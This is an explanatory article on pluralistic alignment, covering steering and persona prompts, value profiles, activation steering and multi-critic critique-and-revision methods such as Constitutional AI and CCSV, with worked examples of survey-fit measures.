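# Steering prompts and collective critique: fitting a language model's answers to the values of a group

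## What are steering prompts and collective critique?

Steering prompts and collective critique are two ways of fitting a language model's answers to the values of a group without retraining the model. A steering prompt is text in the model's input that states whose values, views or priorities the answer should reflect. In collective critique, several models or people point out faults in the same draft, and a model rewrites it to address their objections. Both methods belong to a field called pluralistic alignment. According to *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), the field starts from the idea that disagreement between people is part of what a model has to get right, whereas much existing practice averages it away.

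An employer might ask a model for a memo on home working that managers, office staff and parents of small children can all accept. In *Plurals*, Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues (2025) motivate their system with a similar case, in which a chief executive wants to know which parts of a work-from-home memo will worry employees. They ask which viewpoint the model should take when the employees hold different ones.

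The managers, staff and parents are the memo's stakeholders, meaning people whom an answer affects or who are entitled to a say in it. Some stakeholders may never use the chatbot. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, call such people indirect stakeholders and give the example of patients whose doctor uses a model to take clinical notes. They offer no formula for deciding which indirect stakeholders to put first, but they suggest looking for people who have little say in the design and people whom the system is most likely to harm. The employer has therefore already made a choice by listing these three groups, which leaves out, for example, the cleaners, whose shifts depend on how many desks are in use.

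### What a model does with a request

A large language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. Its developers first train it on vast amounts of text to predict the next word from the words before it. They then fine-tune it, or train it further on selected data, to answer questions and follow instructions. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Anthropic's Claude models, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. To produce an answer, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

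Suppose the memo has got as far as "Staff may work from home on", and the model gives the word "two" a probability of 50 per cent, "Fridays" 30 and "any" 20. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so a run that draws "two" goes on to describe a weekly allowance of days, while a run that draws "Fridays" describes a fixed day. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of word is. The software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "two" rises from 50 to about 66 per cent. Anthropic cautions that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at a temperature of zero. This variation is useful for collective critique because one model, sampled five times on the same draft, can supply five different critiques.

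A model's prompt is everything it receives as input. In most products, part of the prompt comes from whoever set the product up, and this part is called the system prompt. Microsoft's *System prompt engineering* defines it as a set of natural-language instructions that runs behind the scenes and shapes every response by setting the model's role, tone and format and what it should avoid. The user's message arrives separately. In an example from Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a single sentence in the system prompt tells the model it is a Python coding assistant, and the user's message contains only the question.

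A model with no steering prompt still has leanings. Developers commonly fine-tune models on human ratings of sample answers. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that this fits the model to an average preference and treats the differences between people as noise. That average may not suit this company's parents or its managers.

### The memo, steered and then criticised

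The employer could start with a steering prompt, written as a system prompt: "Managers, office staff and parents of small children must all be able to accept what you write. Give weight to team cover, to fairness for people whose jobs keep them on site, and to predictable hours." The user then asks for the memo. Suppose the model writes that everyone comes in from Tuesday to Thursday, nine to half past five, and works at home on Monday and Friday, with exceptions at the manager's discretion.

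A persona prompt is a steering prompt that tells the model to answer as a described person or a member of a described group ("You work in accounts and have two children under five"). Wu and Bodhwani describe a range of steering prompts, from bare labels, such as a country or an age group, through stated values and roles, to records of what people chose or said. Given only a label, the model fills in the parents' wishes from whatever its training text associates with parents. It has less to infer if the employer pastes in forty replies from last spring's staff survey.

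The same draft then goes to three critics. The manager objects that "discretion" will lead to different rules for every team. The member of the office staff is a receptionist who cannot work from home and expects to end up answering the phone for everyone who can. The parent cannot work until half past five because the nursery closes then. A model receives the draft and the three objections, and rewrites the draft to set core hours from ten to four, list the grounds for exceptions, and add a phone rota that includes the people at home. This is one pass of a critique-and-revision loop, and the employer can send the new version to the critics again.

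The writer of a steering prompt has to anticipate problems, while a critic can spot them in an actual sentence if it has the relevant information. A model playing a parent may well bring up nursery hours, since parents have written a lot about them. But it can't take into account that the only nursery near this office closes at half past five unless someone puts that in its prompt. Drawing more samples from the same model won't supply that fact.

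Some objections conflict. If the manager also wants the whole team present until half past five because clients ring late, no wording will satisfy both the manager and the parent. One sampled revision may keep the late finish and another may drop it, so a person or a rule has to choose between them.

### Who criticises, against what, and who decides

The methods in this field differ first in where the critiques come from. They can all come from the model that wrote the draft, as in collective-critique and self-voting (CCSV), which Lahoti, Blumm and colleagues introduced in *Improving Diversity of Demographic Representation in Large Language Models* (2023). They can come from other models trained on different data. They can also come from role-played people. Plurals, a software library by Ashkinaze and colleagues, can turn the demographics and political views of a real respondent to the American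 National Election Studies, a large survey of US citizens, into a persona prompt. Or real people can write the critiques, as in the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (Ratto, Moturu and Silver, 2026) distinguishes between two kinds of role-play, playing a role and playing a persona. It defines a role as a position with obligations, permitted sources of evidence, limits of authority, and conditions under which its holder should defer to someone else. A persona imitates a type of person. In the memo case, the manager is a role, and the company could write down most of what it involves. Being the parent of a small child is a circumstance, and a job description won't help a model simulate it. Simulated managers are therefore probably easier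 to get right than simulated parents.

Critics can also be given different standards to judge against. One instruction might tell them to look for unclear sentences, another to check the memo against a written company principle, and a third to say whether they could accept it. These instructions produce different objections to the same text. CCSV's critics look for a lack of diversity in the people an answer mentions, so they would pass a memo that disrupts every parent's afternoon, as long as its examples featured a varied staff. Plurals offers a ready-made "critique and revise" instruction modelled on Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers under written instructions.

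It also matters whether critics see one another's comments, and Ashkinaze and colleagues provide several arrangements. In an "ensemble", each critic works alone. In a "chain", each sees what earlier critics wrote. In a "graph", the user decides whose comments reach whom, which gives some critics more influence. In one of their code samples, a human resources manager, a public relations officer and a new employee each see the comments of a simulated woman drawn from the survey before reviewing an email about a workplace incident.

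The last step is choosing which revision the employer gets. In CCSV, the model that wrote the revisions chooses among them repeatedly and the most frequent choice wins, a step called self-voting. In Plurals, a further model, the moderator, can merge or summarise what the others wrote. The Habermas Machine, according to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, uses a model's predictions of each participant's ranking to produce a shortlist, and the participants vote. Ratto and colleagues add escalation, which hands the question back to a person. Any rule that turns several judgements into one choice is an aggregation rule, and the list of critics can bias its result before anyone votes. With equal weights, adding a second simulated parent doubles the parents' influence even though nobody in the company has changed their mind.

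### Three senses of serving many people

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "an answer for everyone". Asking a model how many days a week staff should come into the office can illustrate the differences.

The first sense is Overton pluralism, named after the "Overton window" of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. The answer sets out every reasonable position: three fixed days, two days with flexible hours, or each team deciding for itself. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. They recommend this approach for giving advice, where a model that confidently picks one defensible view can sway its user. Its weakness is that somebody must decide what is reasonable, and a badly drawn window creates false balance by including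 fringe positions.

Steerable pluralism is a model's ability to adopt a stated perspective on request. When told to answer for the parents, the model answers faithfully from their point of view. This is useful for customisation, but someone has to decide which perspectives to allow, and a perspective as broad as "parents" can lead to stereotyped answers.

In distributional pluralism the model's answers vary as the population's do. If half the staff want two days, 30 per cent want three and 20 per cent want none, then about fifty of a hundred sampled answers should be "two". In symbols, for a question x, an answer y and a group g:

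P(model answers y, given x and g) ≈ P(a member of g answers y, given x)

Researchers who use a model to stand in for survey respondents want it to express each opinion about as often as the population holds it. This is a poor property in a customer-service assistant, and it means the model reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are. Someone must also choose which population the model should match.

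Steering prompts fit the second sense almost by definition, although an employer can also use a prompt to request a range of views. Ashkinaze and colleagues place their hand-written personas under the second sense and their nationally representative ones under the third. CCSV is closest to the first, but it widens the range of people an answer mentions, and only incidentally the range of opinions.

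The memo fits none of the three. Listing every reasonable policy would not set one, and announcing two office days with a probability of one half would make no sense. The employer needs a group statement, a single text that people with different wishes can jointly accept, which is also what the Habermas Machine produces. Sorensen and colleagues treat consensus-seeking systems separately. They imagine a jury whose members each score an answer, and a function that combines the scores into one. A group statement may serve a group well and still hide how divided it is, so Wu and Bodhwani want evaluations of consensus methods to report any loss of perspectives alongside the gain in agreement.

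### Three tests of success

Claims that a method "works" rest on one of three kinds of evidence. The weakest is that the output changed. If the employer adds "answer as a parent of small children" and the memo now mentions nurseries, steering has had an effect, but that effect may have nothing to do with what parents actually value.

A stricter test compares the output with independent evidence of what the group thinks. Suppose a survey finds that 70 per cent of the company's parents would rather choose their own office days than have fixed ones. The model favours free choice in 40 of 100 samples without steering and in 95 with the parent persona. The output has moved by 55 points, but its distance from the survey result has shrunk only from 30 points to 25. Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring faithful steering as the distance before steering minus the distance after it, which here is 5 points.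 If the persona pushed the model to 100, the score would be zero. They also want the comparison to include questions on which the groups barely differ, because a model that invents a disagreement there is relying on a stereotype.

A match can also mislead. Suppose the company has equal numbers of managers and parents, and 80 per cent of the managers and 20 per cent of the parents favour fixed days. A model that swapped the two figures would be wrong about both groups by 60 points but still reproduce the company-wide figure of 50 per cent exactly, as Wu and Bodhwani show with the same numbers. A model can also reach the same conclusions for different reasons. For example, it might grant the same home-working requests as the personnel department while relying on seniority instead of childcare. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, study language models that have to apply an organisation's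 own policy. They fit the same statistical model to the organisation's past decisions and to the language model's, then compare the weight that each gives to the facts of a case.

The third test is endorsement, in which members of the group read the text and say whether they accept it or prefer it to an alternative. This is the test that matters for the memo, and its result can differ from that of the second test. Parents who told the survey that they wanted free choice may accept two fixed days once the memo gives them a month's notice and a reason. The approval has to come from actual parents, not from a model playing a parent or a hired rater with no children. The result also depends on which options people are offered. If every revision keeps three office days, a vote among the revisions cannot reveal that the parents would have preferred two.

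## How far can a steering prompt move a model toward a group's views?

Most evidence on whether steering prompts work comes from studies in which researchers ask a model opinion survey questions with and without the prompt. The results depend on what the prompt contains, which group it names and how the researchers measure how close the model's answers are to the group's.

### What goes into the prompt

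The simplest steering prompt names a group. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, ask a model to answer as if it were, for example, "a person born and raised in a Latin American country". Even a prompt this short can be written in several ways. For *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) collected the prompts of 47 earlier papers and sorted them by format. Some assign the role directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), some describe the person from outside ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), and some lay out an interview in which the respondent has already stated her gender and race. The prompts also differ in whether they convey the group with a plain description, with labelled fields like those on a form, or with only a title and surname, such as "Ms. Hernandez". Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, also tries a short first-person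 biography.

Other prompts list the values a person ranks highest, show how the group answered other questions, describe how an organisation weighs the facts of a case, or use the group's language throughout. A prompt can also ask for diversity without naming a group, but this approach failed in the CCSV study.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

Shibani Santurkar and colleagues set the pattern for these tests in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They built a dataset, OpinionQA, from the Pew Research Center's surveys of US adults and compared models' answers with those of dozens of demographic groups. The models' answers fit some groups better than others, and naming a group in the prompt improved the fit only to a limited extent. Later researchers have largely kept the paper's measure of fit.

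Suppose a survey asks whether office days should be fixed and offers three answers: disagree (1), neutral (2) and agree (3). The group splits 25/50/25 per cent. The model picks "neutral" every time, so its split is 0/100/0. Both averages are 2. But to turn the model's answers into the group's, someone would have to move 25 per cent of them one step down the scale and another 25 per cent one step up. That comes to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 steps per answer, and the name for this quantity is the Wasserstein distance. For any ordered scale,

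W = sum over the options r of |F_model(r) − F_group(r)|

where F(r) is the share of answers at option r or below. Here the group's cumulative shares are 0.25, 0.75 and 1, the model's are 0, 1 and 1, and the differences again add up to 0.5.

On a scale with N options, the distance can't exceed N − 1 steps. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from one gives the alignment score:

alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1) = 1 − 0.5 / 2 = 0.75

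Researchers average this score over all the questions, and 1 means a perfect match. The model in the example matches the group's average and most common answer, but it scores only 0.75 because it always gives the same answer.

A model that answers 50/50/0 also scores 0.75, though its error is a lean toward "disagree". A model that picks at random, with a third of its answers on each option, scores about 0.92 without reflecting anything about the group. A score in the high 0.8s may therefore be less impressive than it sounds, and comparing it with the score of an unsteered model or of random answers is more informative than the score alone.

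Researchers also differ in how they measure the model's split across answers. Lutz and colleagues use the probability the model gives each option. Williams and colleagues sample 500 answers per question and count them. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, have the model write out the percentages, as if describing the public to someone else. Results from the three methods aren't interchangeable, because a model might describe a divided public well and still give nearly the same answer each time it answers as a member of that public.

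### Small gains from wording, and a loss of spread

Lutz and colleagues tested all nine combinations of format and description on five open-weight models, using 100 OpinionQA questions and eight groups defined by gender and ethnicity. In the best-fitting model, OLMo-2-7B, the interview format reduced the average distance between the model's answers and those of the real groups from 0.14 to 0.12 when the prompt described the group in words. Random answers had a distance of 0.25. Surnames did not improve this model's survey fit, even in the interview format. They did make the models' free-text self-descriptions less stereotyped, which matters more for role-played critics.

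The choice of model mattered much more than the wording of the prompt. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, two of the largest models in the comparison, fitted the groups worse than random answers did, probably because they were too certain. Llama-3.3-70B gave a single option a probability above 0.999 in 88 per cent of cases, and real groups are seldom so unanimous. Like the model that always answers "neutral", it was good at picking the majority's answer but poor at matching the spread of answers within a group.

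Does the persona itself add to this loss of variety? Williams and colleagues compared persona prompts with fine-tuning on one small model, Phi-3-mini. The fine-tuned versions, together called OpinionGPT, were trained on Reddit forums where members of a particular group answer questions, such as AskAGerman. They tested both methods on 193 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries.

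Persona prompts moved the model closer to nine of the ten groups, while fine-tuning moved it closer to all ten, and usually by more. The average distance was 0.219 with personas and 0.198 with fine-tuning. The two methods differed more in how varied the answers were. The variance was 0.075 with personas and 0.109 with fine-tuning, where an even split between the two ends of a scale would be 0.25. Personas made the answers less varied than those of the unsteered model, which were already too uniform for most groups. Fine-tuning often produced more disagreement than the real group had.

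With the liberal persona, all the valid samples gave the same answer on 17 questions, compared with 6 for the version fine-tuned on a liberal forum and 10 for the unsteered model. But the personas for men, women and older people produced fewer such questions than the unsteered model did, so unanimity can explain only part of the lost spread. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 increased the variance of the persona answers only from 0.068 to 0.078, and it also increased the share of unusable answers.

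Faithful simulated groups should also reproduce how opinions on different questions are related. For example, if the real groups that care most about family also tend to want more respect for authority, the simulated groups should too. Williams and colleagues calculated the correlation between every pair of questions across the ten groups, then compared the pattern in the model's answers with the pattern in the human answers. The patterns from two random halves of the human respondents matched almost perfectly, at 0.999. Persona prompts reached 0.158 and fine-tuning 0.090. A prompted model can therefore give passable answers to individual questions without reproducing how those answers are related across real groups.

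In the researchers' checks, reversing the order of the answer options moved the average answer by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is close to the remaining distance between the personas and the groups. The researchers balanced this out by reversing the order in half the samples, but an employer who asks a small model only once can't do that.

### The group's own answers and its own language

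Liu and colleagues tested eight models on 144 World Values Survey questions in ten countries. They compared an unsteered prompt, a persona prompt that asks the model to pretend to be from the country, and a persona prompt with five examples of how that country's respondents divided on other questions. They ran each version in English and in the country's language. The table gives the average alignment scores for the two countries they report in most detail.

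| Prompt | China, in English | China, in Chinese | Germany, in English | Germany, in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.841 | 0.861 |
| Persona | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| Persona and five real examples | 0.860 | 0.877 | 0.858 | 0.890 |

For China and Germany, translation alone does about as well on average as an English persona prompt, and it improves the prompts it is combined with. This is a weaker result than Liu and colleagues' conclusion that changing the language steers models more effectively than existing methods. For GPT-5, the strongest model they tested, the persona was clearly better. It raised the score for China from 0.835 to 0.895, whereas Chinese alone raised it to 0.860, and switching to German without a persona slightly lowered the fit with Germany. Across all ten countries, the local language improved the score in over 82 per cent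 of 240 comparisons.

The language of a prompt is also an imprecise way to specify a group. Argentina, Chile and Uruguay were all in the sample, and writing a prompt in Spanish can't distinguish between them. Nor will the choice of language separate managers from parents in a company where everyone speaks German.

A steering prompt can include examples of real answers from almost any group. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) compared a persona prompt alone with one that also included answered questions. With real answers as examples, Llama-3.1-70B correctly predicted a country's most common answer to new questions 71.2 per cent of the time, and a US political group's 81.0 per cent of the time. With the persona alone, its accuracy on the country questions was about eight points lower.

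More surprisingly, examples that the model made up worked as well as real ones. The procedure starts with random answers for the group and changes them one by one, searching for the set in which each answer is easiest to predict from the others. With these examples the scores were 71.7 and 81.9 per cent. Mahbub and colleagues then made the invented answers inconsistent with one another while keeping the same proportion correct, and the scores fell by about eight points on both datasets. Their explanation is that a consistent set of examples brings out a profile of the group that the model picked up in training.

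Their measure of success ignores how opinion is spread within a group. It counts a prediction as correct if it matches the group's most common answer, so a model that always says "neutral" would get full marks for a group in which half are neutral and a quarter fall on each side. Answers chosen because they predict one another may also make the group's views look more consistent than they are, and this test would not reveal that. Where people are available to answer, Mahbub and colleagues suggest asking them the questions on which the model is least certain about the group. Real answers to those questions improved the model's later predictions more than the same number of answers to arbitrary questions.

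### Values in place of demographics

A prompt can contain a value profile, a record of what someone cares about, instead of a demographic label. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, measured these profiles with a 57-item questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 basic values, which include security, achievement and caring for others. They chose 152 varied profiles from a representative sample of 959 Americans and had Llama-3.1-8B give advice on dilemmas in which values conflict.

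Their most successful prompt leaves out most of the profile. For each value v, the system multiplies the importance u of the value to the user, relative to that user's average, by its relevance r to the question (0, 0.5 or 1):

s(v) = u(v) × r(v)

The prompt then names the two values with the highest scores, along with any relevant ones that the user rates below average. For example, a user who rates security at 1.2 and achievement at −0.8 might ask about leaving a steady job for a risky promotion. Both values are relevant, so the prompt includes instructions to stress security and play down achievement, but it omits the user's views on tradition.

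Another model rated how strongly each answer expressed each value, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared the resulting ranking of values with the user's own, using a rank correlation (1 for an identical order, 0 for no relation). The correlation was 0.131 without personalisation, and adding the user's age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation raised it only to 0.133. It was 0.292 with a summary of the full value profile and 0.372 with the selected values. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed the same pattern, with correlations of 0.064, 0.067, 0.214 and 0.354.

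The benefit looks smaller to human readers. When 51 people rated some of the answers on a six-point scale, ratings for the selected values rose from 4.44 to 4.62, while those for other relevant values barely changed. The raters judged whether a value was present in the text, so the result doesn't show that users preferred the advice. The study also concerns individuals. If a company averaged the profiles of one parent who puts security first and another who puts achievement first, the result could suit neither.

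Combining the selected values with changes inside the model worked better still. Activation steering, one way to make such changes, adds numbers to the model's internal calculations, or activations, while it generates text. It requires access to those activations, and it has trouble separating values. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, found directions in the activations for four values in debates about climate change, including social justice and duties to future generations. The directions that could steer the model overlapped heavily. At an overlap of 0.7, pushing the model toward one value also pushes it toward the other, 70 per cent as strongly.

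Pan and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the overlapping part in advance. In a test on a three-billion-parameter model, judges compared steered answers with unsteered ones. They found that the steered answer emphasised the intended value more in 55.2 per cent of comparisons before the correction and 56.8 per cent after it. For the other values, the figure dropped from 49.4 to 42.9 per cent. The correction therefore reduced the effect on other values much more than it strengthened the intended effect, which remained modest.

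### Following an organisation's policy

An organisation's views often exist as a record of decisions, and a steering prompt can describe how the organisation reached them. Weller and Barkett derived such descriptions from past cases. They scored how well a model's weighting of the facts matched the organisation's, with 1 for proportional weights, 0 for unrelated weights and −1 for opposite weights.

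One study used 1,000 rulings of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. Without guidance, ten models scored between −0.21 and 0.84 on how closely their weighting of the facts matched the court's. Giving models a description of which facts had counted most with the court raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from −0.06 to about 0.63 and GPT-5.4-nano's from −0.21 to about 0.70, but made little difference to models that already resembled the court. Models that weighed the facts more like the court also agreed with more of its rulings.

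The results were very different on a set of old German credit decisions. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5 per cent of the applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68 per cent, yet they matched the historical rating in 52.5 and 48.3 per cent of cases respectively. Weller and Barkett take this as evidence that models can reach an organisation's decisions without following its decision process. The danger is real, but these figures are weak evidence for it, because half the applicants had good ratings and half had bad ones, so a model that rejected everybody would have been right half the time. Neither model reproduced the bank's decisions to any useful degree. Two models that both matched most of an organisation's decisions but weighed the facts differently would be stronger evidence.

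The policy description had little effect on the credit task, where no model's score rose above 0.21. The models did give more weight to ordinary signs of risk, such as the state of the applicant's current account. But none relied more on whether the applicant was a foreign worker, which had counted in the bank's past decisions, and four of the five relied on it less. That failure may be desirable, but it also means an organisation can't assume a model has adopted every part of a policy just because the policy is in the prompt.

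### Steering a model that scores answers

A reward model gives an answer a numerical score, which can be used to choose between several drafts. Developers also use reward models in fine-tuning as substitutes for human raters. Elle tested whether a prompt could make reward models score answers as a particular group would. Elle showed a reward model an OpinionQA question with each possible answer in turn, converted the scores into shares, and compared these with the group's real answers.

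None of the three forms of prompt that Elle tried (a biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a demographic question with its answer) reliably improved the fit. Most of the models ranked better without steering. On a separate test, steering made two reward models more likely to favour stereotyped sentences and one less likely. Steering may have failed because developers train reward models to judge answers to a user, so a description of an imaginary survey respondent is unfamiliar input. Elle collected most of the data in 2024, and newer reward models may behave differently. Until somebody shows otherwise, an employer shouldn't expect "the reader is a parent" to make a reward model pick the memo that parents would pick.

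### From one setting to another

A persona prompt that works in one test may not work in another. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 57 attributes, from age to appetite for risk, in seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each tested before and after fine-tuning. Each question had two options, A and B. The researchers changed one attribute at a time and measured the change in log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. If a greater appetite for risk raises the probability of A from 50 to 80 per cent, the log odds rise from 0 to about 1.39.

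Fine-tuning changed the models' responsiveness to personas unevenly. In the OLMo-3 model, it strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three kinds of task. Converting the old effects into the new ones with a separate multiplier for each combination predicted answers to new questions slightly better than using a single multiplier in six of the seven pairs, so effects are somewhat regular within a model. But multipliers borrowed from another pair did worse than a single multiplier in 40 of 42 transfers, even after adjustment for overall strength.

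Rewording the prompt did similar damage in all six pairs that Zhou and colleagues tested, but changing the examples or country often did little harm. The rest of the persona matters too. In models that had not yet been fine-tuned, a trait placed inside a full biography kept only 2 to 10 per cent of the effect it had alone. If the fact that matters is that a parent's nursery closes at half past five, adding a page of invented detail about the parent's hobbies may remove most of its effect.

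The same researchers tested whether models that react more strongly to personas better match real US survey answers. In six of eight comparisons, the version of a model that reacted more strongly matched people's answers less well. That version was always the fine-tuned one, so fine-tuning itself may be responsible. Most of the gap in fit came from overconfidence, and adjusting the temperature to match some of the human answers largely removed it.

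Changing the temperature can't correct a model's mistake about which group supports something more. Suppose a model puts support for fixed office days at 99 per cent among parents and 97 per cent among managers. A temperature of 4 lowers these figures to about 76 and 70 per cent, but if managers are actually keener, the order is still wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that models got the direction of such differences right only 57 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Two halves of the human respondents agreed on the direction 95 per cent of the time. This is perhaps the most worrying result for anyone who wants to use a model to show an employer how parents and managers differ.

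### Which groups gain, and which lose

Models start closer to some groups than to others. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 without steering scored 0.897 when compared with the United States and 0.786 when compared with Egypt. How well a prompt works does not depend simply on how familiar the group is. In the tests by Mahbub and colleagues, examples produced large gains for Turkey and Jordan, no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia, and a worse fit for Brazil. Lutz and colleagues found the closest survey fit for Black personas and the poorest for white ones.

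The degree of agreement within a group may explain some of this. Examples helped with Democrats and Republicans but not with Independents, who agree less with one another. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also found it easiest to steer answers toward care and tolerance and hardest toward power, status and achievement. They suspect that fine-tuning has made models' answers cautious and prosocial by default, which a prompt has to overcome. Steered answers may therefore reflect an ambitious person's values less accurately than those of someone who puts other people first.

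The best prompts in these studies combine a description of the group with its real answers to related questions, in the group's own language. If only demographic facts are available, the interview format is a sensible choice, though its advantage is small. For advice to one person, a few relevant values work much better than a demographic label. Prompting can also make results worse. The liberal persona moved Phi-3-mini away from left-leaning respondents, and invented examples reduced OLMo-3-7B's performance on three of four datasets. Most of these results come from small open models, and the strongest model in any of the survey tests is GPT-5, from August 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for current systems.

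An employer can easily test whether a prompt helps. It could put most of the parents' survey answers into the prompt, leave out the answers to a few questions, and ask the model those questions with and without the prompt. If the steered answers are no closer to the parents' answers than the unsteered ones, the employer has no reason to keep the prompt.

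## How do several critiques improve one answer?

When a steering prompt falls short, critics can still help improve the draft it produces. CCSV extends an earlier method that used one critique at a time by collecting five critiques of each draft.

### One critic and one principle

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used a critique-and-revision loop to produce training data for Anthropic. They started with a model that the company had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, and they gave it requests that people had written to provoke bad answers. One example asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The loop has five steps:

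1. The model answers. In the example, it recommends an app for the break-in.
2. The software picks one of 16 written principles at random. Each principle pairs an instruction to criticise with an instruction to revise.
3. The model criticises its answer as the principle directs. Here it objects that using someone else's network invades their privacy and may be illegal.
4. The model rewrites the answer, and the new version advises against the break-in.
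5. The new version replaces the old one, and the loop starts again with another randomly chosen principle.

The researchers ran four rounds for each request and then fine-tuned another model on the revised answers. That model answers users without running the loop, whereas in CCSV and the home-working memo, the loop runs when the request comes in.

Bai and colleagues scored the revisions with reward models trained on human comparisons of answers. The harmlessness score rose with every revision, while the helpfulness score fell. A critique loop improves the qualities its critics are told to check, but it can worsen others. The researchers also read samples and found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, while the benefit of later revisions was less obvious.

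The researchers also tested whether the critique was needed by having the model skip it and rewrite its answer straight away. Small models produced less harmful revisions when they wrote a critique first, but for large models the critique made no noticeable difference. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often made inaccurate or exaggerated criticisms, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than the originals. The revision instruction itself lists the kinds of content to remove, so a revision can help even when the critique is wrong. The researchers kept the critiques mainly because critiques can make the model's reasoning easier to follow. They had chosen the principles ad hoc and thought a larger set of stakeholders should rework them, which later projects have tried.

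Critiques looked more useful, but only under certain conditions, in an OpenAI study from the same year, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). The researchers fine-tuned models on critiques that people had written of short summaries. Human judges found these models' critiques helpful more often than critiques by models without this training, but substantially less often than critiques by people. Rewriting a summary with a critique gave better results than rewriting it directly only if the model first wrote several critiques and kept the one it rated most helpful. That advantage may disappear if direct rewriting gets a similar amount of computing, for example if the model produces eight rewrites and keeps the best.

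The same critiques helped human readers more. Saunders and colleagues asked some people to write summaries with a well-hidden flaw and others to look for it. Readers who saw eight model critiques found the flaw 45 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for readers without them. The share of readers' submitted criticisms that were valid hardly changed (71 per cent with help and 73 without), so readers seem to have ignored most of the bad suggestions. A model told to address every critique is less free to ignore the bad ones.

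Both studies are dated, and current models almost certainly write better critiques. The most useful part of the studies is still their comparison with a rewrite that uses no critique, which is the obvious way to test whether a critic contributes anything.

### From one critique to five

Lahoti and colleagues designed CCSV for requests that don't specify what kind of people the answer should mention. In their example, the model answered "Name some ceos that inspire you" with Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates. CCSV then processed this draft in three stages.

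First, the model received its own answer with an instruction to identify ways the answer lacked diversity and suggest an improvement. The software sampled five critiques. Two suggested only adding more names. One suggested examples other than men, one suggested chief executives from Asia, Africa, South America and elsewhere, and one pointed out that both men were white.

Next, the software put all five critiques into one bulleted list and prompted the model to rewrite the answer based on them. It sampled this step repeatedly too, producing several revisions.

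In the final step, self-voting, the model saw all the revisions together and picked the most diverse one and the one that best answered the question. The winning revision named ten people, including Mary Barra, Ginni Rometty, Satya Nadella and Sundar Pichai, and kept the original two. All ten had run American companies, so the revision largely did not meet the request for people from other parts of the world.

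With five samples at each stage, one round takes 16 generations, while an ordinary answer takes one. The procedure can be repeated, but Lahoti and colleagues report their main results after a single round.

Pooling helps because each critique mentions only some of the faults. If a critique has probability p of mentioning a given fault, the probability that at least one of n independent critiques mentions it is

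1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the example, two of the five critiques mentioned gender. If that rate is typical, a single critique would miss the issue 60 per cent of the time, but all five would miss it about 8 per cent of the time. When a critique has no chance of raising an issue, as with the closing time of the nursery near the office, extra critiques don't help.

Self-voting adapts self-consistency, a technique for arithmetic in which a model solves a problem several times and the most common answer is selected. Numerical answers are easy to count because many are identical. Two lists of chief executives seldom match word for word, so CCSV needs an explicit vote.

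### How to measure the diversity of a list

Lahoti and colleagues used software to find the people named in each answer and looked up their gender and ethnicity in a database. They then calculated two measures from the proportions. Entropy shows how hard it would be to guess the category of a person picked at random from the list:

H = −sum over the categories a of p(a) × log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of the people who belong to category a. For a list of two men and one woman, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, so

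H = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.390 + 0.528 = 0.918 bits

A list of only men scores 0, and an even split between men and women scores 1. The database had three gender categories (male, female and other), so the highest possible score is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits.

The other measure, max-gap, is the share of the largest category minus the share of the smallest. No one on the example list is in the category "other", so the gap is 2/3 − 0 = 0.667. Without that category, it would have been 0.333. With all three categories, even a list of five men and five women has a gap of 0.5, so max-gap is a harsh measure for any attribute with a rare category.

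Neither measure corrects for the length of the list, which matters because two of the five critiques are just requests for more names. Suppose each name a model produces has an independent one-in-five chance of being a woman's, however long the list is. Lists of two names would have an average entropy of 0.32 bits and lists of ten about 0.64, so the longer lists would score twice as high even though each name was no more likely to be a woman's.

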